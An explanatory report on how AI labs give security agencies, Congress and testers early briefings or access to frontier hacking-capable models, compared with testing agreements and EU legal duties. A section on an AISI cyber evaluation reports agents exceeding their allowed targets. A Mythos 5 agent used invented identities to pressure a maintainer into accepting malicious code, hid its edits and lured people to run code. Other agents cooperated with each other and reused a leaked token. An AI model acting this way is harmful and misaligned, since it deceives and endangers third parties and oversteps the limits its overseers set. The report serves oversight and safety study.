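# Early Briefings on AI Capabilities for Security Agencies and Their Effects on Oversight

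## Who learns about a new AI model before the public does

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, usually called labs, build them. The leaders in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab typically has a working model weeks or months before releasing it to the public. During that time, outside testers, chosen customers and, increasingly, officials from intelligence, military and cyber-defence agencies find out what the model can do. Some officials get only an early briefing, in which they hear the lab's account or watch a demonstration. Others get early access, which lets them use or examine the model themselves. Legislators, most other governments and ordinary users find out later, mostly from what the lab decides to publish.

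### One model's path to release

Labs save and test intermediate versions of a model during training, so the staff who run those tests are the first to know that something unusual is coming. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because the company published more dates than labs usually do. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, describes early signs of very strong general capabilities. These signs worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use, in case the model damaged internal systems. Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026.

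Anthropic's testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human steering. Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. It also let some software companies start using the model and briefed senior US officials, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

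Anthropic told the public about the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of this programme, acknowledged that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Everyone else could read a system card of more than 240 pages and technical details of some flaws that developers had already patched. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document that lets its owner prove later that the document existed. Outsiders could therefore tell that Anthropic was withholding information about these flaws, but they could not find out what it was.

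On 9 June Anthropic released a successor, one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to anyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Some outsiders again had access before the release. Anthropic had let selected customers run their own tests on Fable 5, and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that examines frontier models, had made progress in early testing towards a universal jailbreak, as InfoQ (2026) reported. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and a universal one works for a whole class of harmful requests. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. General access returned on 1 July.

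Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the public learned what it could do and fifteen weeks before the public could use any model of its class.

### Officials who knew, and officials who did not

In April 2026, several US government bodies had a stake in a model that could hack, and they learned different things about it at different times.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has two missions, foreign signals intelligence (spying on foreign communications) and cybersecurity (helping to defend American systems), according to its *Mission & Combat Support*. It belongs to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps organisations such as banks and power plants protect themselves, and it has no spying mission. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in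 the White House, coordinates cyber policy. Its head, Sean Cairncross, led the administration's response to the new models, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

The Commerce Department handles technical testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on frontier AI. The centre's web page now uses a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but nearly everything written about the events of 2026 uses the old one.

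Two weeks after the April announcement, the NSA was using Mythos Preview and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had been briefed but had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA, whose job is to warn hospitals and utilities, was therefore without access that the NSA and some 50 private organisations already had. Nobody has established why, and Axios could not say whether the loss of more than a third of CISA's workforce over the previous year played a part. CISA got access in June, and Defense One (2026) noted that federal technology leaders had privately complained of too little guidance from ONCD on how to use the model. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies that took part in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

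Outside the United States, the governments best placed to learn about new models early are close allies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was originally called the AI Safety Institute. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the new name and CAISI's reorientation towards national security as parts of one drift from "safety" to "security". The Five Eyes intelligence alliance consists of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In June 2026 the heads of its cyber agencies warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would transform hacking and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Five of the six signatories lead cyber-defence bodies inside signals-intelligence services, and the exception was CISA's acting director. In most of the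 alliance, then, warning the national cyber defenders also means warning the signals-intelligence service.

### Why the lab knows most

Much of the lab's advantage comes from versions of the model that nobody else has. A "helpful-only" version has no safeguards and complies with any request. Labs need it for measurement because they can learn little about a model's ability from a refusal. To test whether Mythos Preview could help someone design a new biological weapon, Anthropic gave a helpful-only version to biology PhD graduates, asked them to construct catastrophic scenarios and assessed whether the plans would work. Every plan had at least one critical flaw. A member of the public could not repeat that trial. Someone with a Fable 5 subscription also could not easily measure the hacking skill of the underlying model, because an older and weaker model answers any request that the safeguards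 block.

The lab also learns about the model by using it at work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would first use their most advanced systems internally, and Mythos Preview fits the prediction. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use is hard to see because it produces none of the user reports, press coverage, independent research and scrutiny from competitors that a product on the market does. Outsiders therefore depend on what the company discloses. Internal systems may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as the ability to edit the company's code or start new training runs.

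Anthropic disclosed some information about its internal use of Mythos Preview, reporting that staff used the model widely in the later stages of its development and experienced an average fourfold gain in productivity. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) ask how long any model used internally works without human steering, what share of the lab's computing power goes to internal models, and how many of the changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Regulators, like the public, mostly cannot answer these questions. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test data, and are not independently checked.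 They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where the regulator sees protocols before testing begins.

Labs have legitimate reasons to keep details of internal use private, since these could reveal a company's priorities to competitors and help attackers evade its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues accept this, and propose giving the public high-level summaries while regulators and trusted third parties get the sensitive details. So even under this proposal for more transparency, a small group would know more than everyone else. It is still open to debate who should belong to that group and whom its members must answer to.

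### Why outsiders cannot work it out for themselves

Experts can estimate a model's abilities only roughly from its size or published scores. Nobody can yet determine those abilities by inspecting the model's parameters, so even the lab has to run tests, and a model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools. RUSI stresses how much a model's performance depends on the software around it and its operator's skill, and notes that a benchmark score is not the same as value in a real operation.

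Developers are also running out of tests that can measure their newest models. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the top that it can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, and Anthropic based its conclusion about the model's ability to automate research primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The problem grew with Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic fell back on performance trends and on reports from internal users, which it called "inherently subjective". It also admitted that, late in its evaluation, it had discovered oversights that could have made it underestimate the model.

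When a lab briefs an official on a new model, it offers a judgement based partly on its staff's impressions. The official can check that judgement only by having competent testers examine the model, preferably without its safeguards.

Even a concrete demonstration can mislead officials. The June export controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model the company tried afterward, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the report was evidence of a gap in the safeguards and gave officials very little information about what the new model could do that older ones could not.

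### How the early knowledge stays secret

People who learn about a model early usually cannot legally share what they have heard, because it is classified or because they have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Classified information is information that a government has formally marked because it judges that disclosure would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and leaking it can be a crime. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract in which someone promises to keep the information they receive confidential, and anyone who breaks it risks a lawsuit.

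A company can lift confidentiality that it imposed itself. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*, Anthropic at first held its Glasswing partners to confidentiality, then revised the terms so that they could share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. But if an agency classifies what it finds in a lab's model, the lab cannot release the finding, even though it owns the model.

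### From a reporting duty to a race to know

Long before 2026, AI labs were choosing who saw their models first. In 2019 OpenAI was concerned about disinformation, so it released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages and shared it with selected partners. Governments had no formal role in that arrangement.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report to the Commerce Department on its training activities, how it protected the model's parameters and the results of its safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. After that, what federal officials knew about unreleased models depended largely on what the labs agreed to show them, partly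 through voluntary testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Early knowledge of a new AI model became more valuable as models got better at hacking. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and another in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Such flaws are most useful to attackers while the victims are unaware of them. A state that hears of such a model a month before its rivals can use that month to repair its own systems or break into theirs. By June, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme in which the government sees the strongest models before anyone else outside the lab. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress,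 a left-leaning Washington think tank, describes the 2023 order's requirements as small compared with what followed.

Both arrangements give officials information early, and the company reports of 2023 were no more public than the briefings of 2026. But anyone could read the 2023 threshold and argue about it, and the reports went to a civilian department. The later threshold is secret, and the agencies with early knowledge include one that can use the models for espionage. Early knowledge strengthens oversight if officials use it to test the lab's claims and warn the people at risk, and if they then have to account for what they did. But if officials keep the knowledge to themselves, and the fact that they have it is treated as a reason for legislators, courts and the public not to ask questions, it replaces oversight.

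## What counts as a privileged early briefing

News reports use the word "briefing" for almost any contact in which a lab tells officials about a model. It may be a private call to a cabinet secretary or a product demonstration in front of fifty people, and these have very different consequences for oversight. Five questions help to tell the cases apart:

1. Whom does the lab tell? An agency that protects hospitals will use a warning differently from an agency that breaks into foreign networks.
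2. What do these people get? They may get only the lab's claims. They may watch a demonstration, for which the lab still picks the task. Or they may use the model themselves and discover things that the lab did not mention.
3. How long before others do they get it? The public learns about a model on one date and can use it on another, and the gap may be long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with no plan to put it on general sale.
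4. What must they keep secret, and does the duty come from law, from a contract or only from courtesy?
5. What does the lab get in return? Payment is the obvious answer, but a lab may also want help with testing, friendlier policy, or a record of having given warning.

A briefing is privileged when the lab leaves out other people who would act differently if they had the information. A water company that learned in March about a model able to break into its systems could have made repairs sooner, and a congressional committee could have called witnesses. A privileged briefing may still be justified, since anything a lab tells every water company will probably reach criminals too.

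### Contacts that resemble a briefing

A privileged briefing is often deliberately limited to a small audience. A company giving a sales demonstration wants as many suitable buyers as it can get, because leaving people out costs it money, and it usually shows them something it has already announced.

An incident report describes something that has already happened, so investigators can compare it with computer logs and what the victims saw. Late in 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to attack roughly 30 targets, with the AI handling 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A briefing on a new model, by contrast, is largely a forecast, and there may be no logs or victims to check it against.

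The law sets the recipient, contents and deadline of a legal notification, such as the company reports under President Biden's 2023 order. Nobody has pointed to a law that required the briefings of April 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have chosen whom to brief.

A request for approval gives the official the power to refuse. In practice, a briefing is hard to distinguish from such a request, because a company that expects trouble whenever officials dislike its plans comes close to asking permission when it tells them about one. Later that spring, Anthropic planned to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and Trump administration officials opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*.

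A rough way to tell a briefing from a sales pitch or a request for approval is to consider what happens if the official does nothing. A seller loses a sale and an applicant has to wait for approval, but a lab that has only given a briefing carries on as before.

### When the official may also be a customer

Many of the officials whom labs brief work for state customers, government bodies that buy or use the labs' models, and others work for bodies that want to become customers. On 17 April 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported that they discussed the use of Mythos within government and Anthropic's wider plans and security practices. The administration was seeking wider access to the model at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss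 Mythos Access* (2026). So in the same meeting, the officials were hearing about the company's security and negotiating for its product.

When a lab briefs an agency that is both a buyer and an overseer, both sides have reasons to hold back. The agency wants to hear that the model is powerful and that the lab has the risks under control, so the lab has little reason to volunteer that the model or its safeguards are weaker than they look. The official being briefed may hesitate to press a supplier whose product the agency is waiting for.

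Customers often test what they buy harder than an official who only has to write a memo, and an agency that uses a model every day will find faults that no briefing would mention. But customers test whether a product is useful to them, and they have no particular reason to tell anyone else what they find. A security agency also has several reasons not to share its findings.

The labs probably want Washington's goodwill more than its money. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), while the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year by February 2026 and more than $47 billion by May. By April 2026 Anthropic was suing the administration, which had told agencies to stop using the company's products after a dispute over military contract terms.

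### Anthropic and the Trump administration

The earliest dated report of Anthropic's warnings comes from 29 March, nine days before the public announcement. According to Axios, the company was then privately telling top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026.

The warnings may well have started earlier. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports that an Anthropic official told reporters the company had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities "prior to any external release". The official named CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, "among others". It is unclear whether "external release" includes giving the model to corporate partners, many of whom had been using it for several weeks by 7 April. If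 it does, the first officials heard about Mythos before those partners had it. If it refers to the April announcement, some companies may have known more than the government did for part of March.

Vice President JD Vance became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. About a week before the announcement, Vance and Bessent questioned technology executives about the security of AI models. The heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike were on the call, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the chief executives of several of the largest US banks in person, according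 to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. Most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings when they were invited.

Anthropic intends to continue these briefings. "We'll talk to them about the next models as well," its co-founder Jack Clark said on 13 April, in Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) gives a longer version of his remarks, in which he also called for new ways for government to work with the companies building such systems. That call is the closest Anthropic has come to saying publicly what it hopes to get from the arrangement.

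| | Anthropic's briefings on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Whom the lab told | Senior US officials, including CISA and CAISI; full attendance unknown |
| What they got | An account of the model's offensive and defensive hacking abilities, plus an offer of help with evaluating it |
| How long before others | At least nine days before the announcement of 7 April |
| Duties of secrecy | Private talks; whether any were classified is unknown |
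| What the lab got | No known payment; probably goodwill and a hearing on policy |
| Sources | Axios, Nextgov/FCW, Platformer, Cyber Daily |

This is the clearest case of a privileged early briefing. The company chose which officials to brief, told them about a model the public could not examine, and left out most of the organisations that would have to repair their systems.

A leak in late March made the briefings somewhat less privileged. Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post through a misconfigured publishing system, and Fortune obtained it. The draft called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", so anyone who followed the news knew the main claim before April. Officials still had the advantage of more detail and the chance to ask the company questions.

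### OpenAI's demonstration and the allied governments

GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests for security work and can analyse compiled programs for flaws without their source code. OpenAI announced it on 14 April in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Applicants had to prove their identity and show that they were defenders, and those in the highest tiers would get the model. OpenAI told reporters the same day that it was not yet offering the model to US agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

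Two days later, OpenAI said in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it had given the model to CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute so they could evaluate its hacking abilities and safeguards. Unlike even an expert audience, evaluators who run their own tests don't have to rely solely on what the company tells them.

Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that OpenAI demonstrated the model in Washington on 21 April to about 50 cyber-defence practitioners from across the federal government. Some came from national security agencies, and most handled day-to-day cyber work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told them that the company's approach would let organisations such as local water utilities use advanced tools. Sasha Baker, who leads its national security policy, hoped to work with departments to choose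 the most important uses and share threat intelligence. In the same week, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes alliance to get them vetted and signed up.

| | Washington event, 21 April | Five Eyes briefings, same week |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the lab told | About 50 federal cyber practitioners | Allied governments; names and numbers unknown |
| What they got | A demonstration and a route to access | A briefing and a route to access |
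| How long before others | A week after the announcement, but while use was still restricted | The same |
| Duties of secrecy | Unknown | Unknown |
| What the lab got | Possible users and partners in sharing threat intelligence | Possible users in allied states |
| Sources | Axios, OpenAI | Axios |

The Washington event is borderline, and looks more like a sales demonstration than a warning. The public had known about the product for a week, and government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. The event might still count as privileged if OpenAI showed the audience results that were missing from its public posts and that other defenders therefore did not have, but not if it only demonstrated the published features.

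The Five Eyes briefings are borderline for a different reason. Their purpose was plainly commercial, but selling to a short list of allies also determines which governments hear about a hacking tool first. This matters less if other governments could apply on equal terms. OpenAI said it aimed to base access on objective checks and avoid picking who may defend themselves, which fits poorly with favoring one intelligence alliance. It would be less troubling if OpenAI briefed these governments first only because they were the easiest customers.

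### The NSA had the model and CISA had the briefing

Access to Mythos Preview within the US government followed no visible plan. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reported that only a "patchwork" of agencies had it at the end of April. The NSA and CAISI had access, but CISA did not. Treasury was negotiating for its own access, and the national cyber director was among those negotiating for civilian agencies more broadly.

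Even the White House gave mixed signals about agencies' access to Mythos. The Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* reports that on 14 April the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed officials at Cabinet departments about protections that would allow their agencies to start using it. But Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) then quoted an official as saying that Barbaccia's own office, the Office of Management and Budget, was "not giving access to anything to agencies".

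Two people told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos, even though its parent department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was defending that label in court. One of them said that use was spreading within the department. Anthropic had not named the NSA among its partners, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* places it among the original 40 or so organisations, which would mean that it had the model by early April at the latest.

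| | NSA in April | CISA in April |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency got | Use of the model | The lab's account of the model |
| How long before others | Start date unknown; general users never got this model | The account before 7 April; the model itself in June |
| Duties of secrecy | Neither side announced the access; terms unknown | Unknown |
| What the lab got | A user inside the department that was blacklisting it | Nothing visible |
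| Sources | Axios, TechRepublic | Axios, Defense One |

The NSA was clearly privileged, but it received early access to the model, which goes well beyond a briefing. Staff could test the model on problems they chose and did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it could do. According to Anthropic's system card, partners' terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. It is unclear whether the NSA accepted the same terms, or what it did with the model at first. Other organisations mostly used it to search their own networks for weaknesses.

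CISA's case shows how quickly a briefing loses its value. The agency knew things that the public did not until 7 April, when Anthropic published a long technical report that must have removed much of that advantage. The NSA's advantage lasted because it could run the model on its own systems, and no publication could replace that. Counting only whether an agency "knew about Mythos" would treat the two agencies as equal, even though CISA could only read about the model.

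Most civilian agencies were briefed even later. Anthropic held sessions for agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, mainly on how to defend against attacks by models of this kind, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

### Congress hears behind closed doors

Soon after the announcement, in the week to 14 April, staff on at least three congressional committees held or requested briefings from Anthropic, according to a Politico report relayed by Rajan (2026) in *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*. The best-documented meetings were on 23 April, when Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. A committee aide told Axios, in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced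 cyber models*, that the companies covered their recent models and what these meant for critical infrastructure. They also discussed a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several other House and Senate committees, and the White House, in the same week.

| | House Homeland Security staff, 23 April |
|---|---|
| Whom the labs told | Committee staff, in separate meetings with each company; numbers unknown |
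| What they got | Accounts of the models and their implications; whether they saw a demonstration is unknown |
| How long before others | 16 days after the Mythos announcement and nine days after the GPT-5.4-Cyber announcement |
| Duties of secrecy | Classified |
| What the labs got | A hearing with a committee active on AI policy |
| Sources | Axios |

The committee's staff were briefed later than the executive branch. Axios had reported warnings to top officials 25 days before the staff briefing. The briefing was not early relative to the public either, except that most people still could not use the models. Its secrecy makes it a borderline case, because the staff could not tell a utility or a constituent anything they learned beyond the published reports. Elected members of the committee met separately with Anthropic executives in mid-May.

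The labs had a stake in these briefings beyond courtesy, because a company that explains a new danger to the people drafting its rules also helps decide which dangers they think about. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, was discussing AI with Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced a bill for a federal AI framework the following week. Anthropic described the meeting as part of its regular contact with Congress, and it may have been only that.

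In another briefing in the week of 23 April, committee members saw how jailbroken models could help a person carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that most of what they had seen was "readily off the shelf". The briefing alarmed members at least as much as a secret would have, but it was hardly privileged, since outsiders could get much the same tools and check what the members were shown.

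### How much detail the officials got

Public accounts of these meetings rely heavily on company spokespeople and unnamed sources. No attendance list for Anthropic's briefings or copy of what the company presented has been published. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment to Axios when it reported that the agency lacked access.

The biggest unknown is how much detail the officials received. "Full capabilities" could mean a general statement that the model finds serious flaws in every major operating system, which would give an agency reason to prepare. It could also mean the specifics of unrepaired flaws, which an agency could use to get into other people's computers. American agencies already keep stocks of such flaws for future use, as Nextgov/FCW notes. On 7 April Anthropic withheld the details of many unrepaired flaws from the public, and it is unclear whether any of the officials it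 briefed had seen them.

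## How pre-deployment testing agreements differ from briefings

Officials who have a testing agreement with a lab can answer many of these questions for themselves. The lab gives a government evaluator access to a model, normally before release, and the evaluator decides what to test. The evaluator can also run the same test on unreleased models from two rival labs, which neither lab can do.

The main evaluators are CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, and both depend on the labs' consent. European Union law instead requires labs to notify officials and keep records.

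### The steps of an agreement

Pre-deployment testing starts with a signed agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American ones in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a Commerce Department spokesperson described the two partnerships as ongoing and said they "reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what two parties intend to do and is usually not binding.

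On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. xAI had already signed an earlier agreement by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* summarises the new terms but omits several that matter for oversight, such as how early a lab should deliver a model and whether the lab can veto publication of the results.

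The lab then gives the evaluator the model. NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, much like the helpful-only versions that labs use in their own tests. An evaluator with one of these versions can see much more of what the model can do than any paying customer can.

AISI tests models' hacking ability in two ways. Narrow tasks, at four levels of difficulty, each measure one skill. Cyber ranges are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The range has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes it could still fail against a well-defended company.

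Evaluators can do some pre-deployment testing in ordinary offices, but other tests need classified settings. For example, to find out whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, they may have to ask it secret questions. CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations, and its agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

Experts from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations. They also give regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. When the group began in November 2024, its members included the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. A lab that signs with a civilian testing centre may therefore also be opening its model to a spy agency, and the lab's customers have no way to know which agencies took part in a given test.

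After testing, the evaluator tells the lab what it found, and the lab decides what to fix. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

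The last step is to publish the results or withhold them. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published detailed evaluations of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, shortly after the labs released them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models, but the public has seen very few of the results.

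### Nineteen actions on the live internet

AISI's cyber evaluations of July 2026 are the best-documented example of testers learning something they could not have learned from a briefing. Mythos 5 had already been with trusted partners for almost seven weeks, so these were not pre-release tests. AISI was running a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. But it tested the models in a form that the labs did not sell, and it had that access only because the labs treated it as a trusted testing partner.

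AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. According to OpenAI (2026), each AI agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions listed the networks the agent could attack and several systems that were off limits.

AISI's two most important set-up choices were to give the agents live internet access, so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and to switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity. Nobody told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet.

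In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

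One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another lab's agent had left in the open. In its other unauthorised action, it put a server containing attack code within reach of the public internet, though the set-up did not work.

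The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attempts from succeeding.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run. The other nine runs were among Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five. That proportion is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Agents were picking up what earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. But some agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

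The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided open internet access and disabled the classifiers. His criticism of the test design is fair, and AISI largely accepted it. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff learned of the problem on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

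The agents' attacks may have been predictable, but their methods were less so. AISI said it had never before seen agents use social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) against real targets. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that a model can do these things under permissive conditions, but weak evidence of how a product with its filters on will behave.

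OpenAI could not have included the episode in a briefing, because it learned of it from AISI on 3 August. A candid lab might still have given officials a general warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed in the preceding days that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). But neither company could have described what its model did on AISI's range, or how one lab's model would use what another's had left behind.

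Others can also check parts of AISI's account. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules, and OpenAI published its own description of what GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI intends to have METR, an independent evaluation organisation, review the incident. The Mythos briefings of March and April have no similar outside checks.

AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the cyber-defence arm of Britain's signals-intelligence service, on the day of the discovery, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The public learned of it about a week later. This delay is easy to defend, since AISI was still finding out what the agents had done and whom it needed to warn. Even so, testing by a relatively open institute gave a security agency early information.

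### The legal duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires labs to tell officials about some models rather than leaving disclosure voluntary. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Labs plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends.

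The notice contains little information about what a model can do. The developer must also keep technical documentation on how it built and tested the model, and provide this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. It has to test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

The Commission can demand further information. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties.

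A lab does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model in Europe. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but it has to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so most of the documentation is not public.

The main advantage over a briefing is that the recipient and the minimum contents do not depend on the lab's goodwill. A company on bad terms with the Commission still has to notify it, whereas nobody could have compelled Anthropic to warn an administration it was suing. The main weakness is that the developer writes most of the documents. Unless the Commission uses its power to test, it gets a longer, more formal version of the lab's own account, although a lab that submits false information risks a fine.

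### Briefing, testing and legal duty compared

| | Early briefing | Voluntary testing agreement | EU legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The lab decides what to tell | Evaluators choose the tests, but the lab can withhold the model | The law sets the minimum contents, but the lab writes most of the documents |
| Verifiability | Officials can ask questions but cannot check the answers | Evaluators can repeat their tests; outsiders depend on what they publish | The Commission can demand documents and, under some conditions, test the model |
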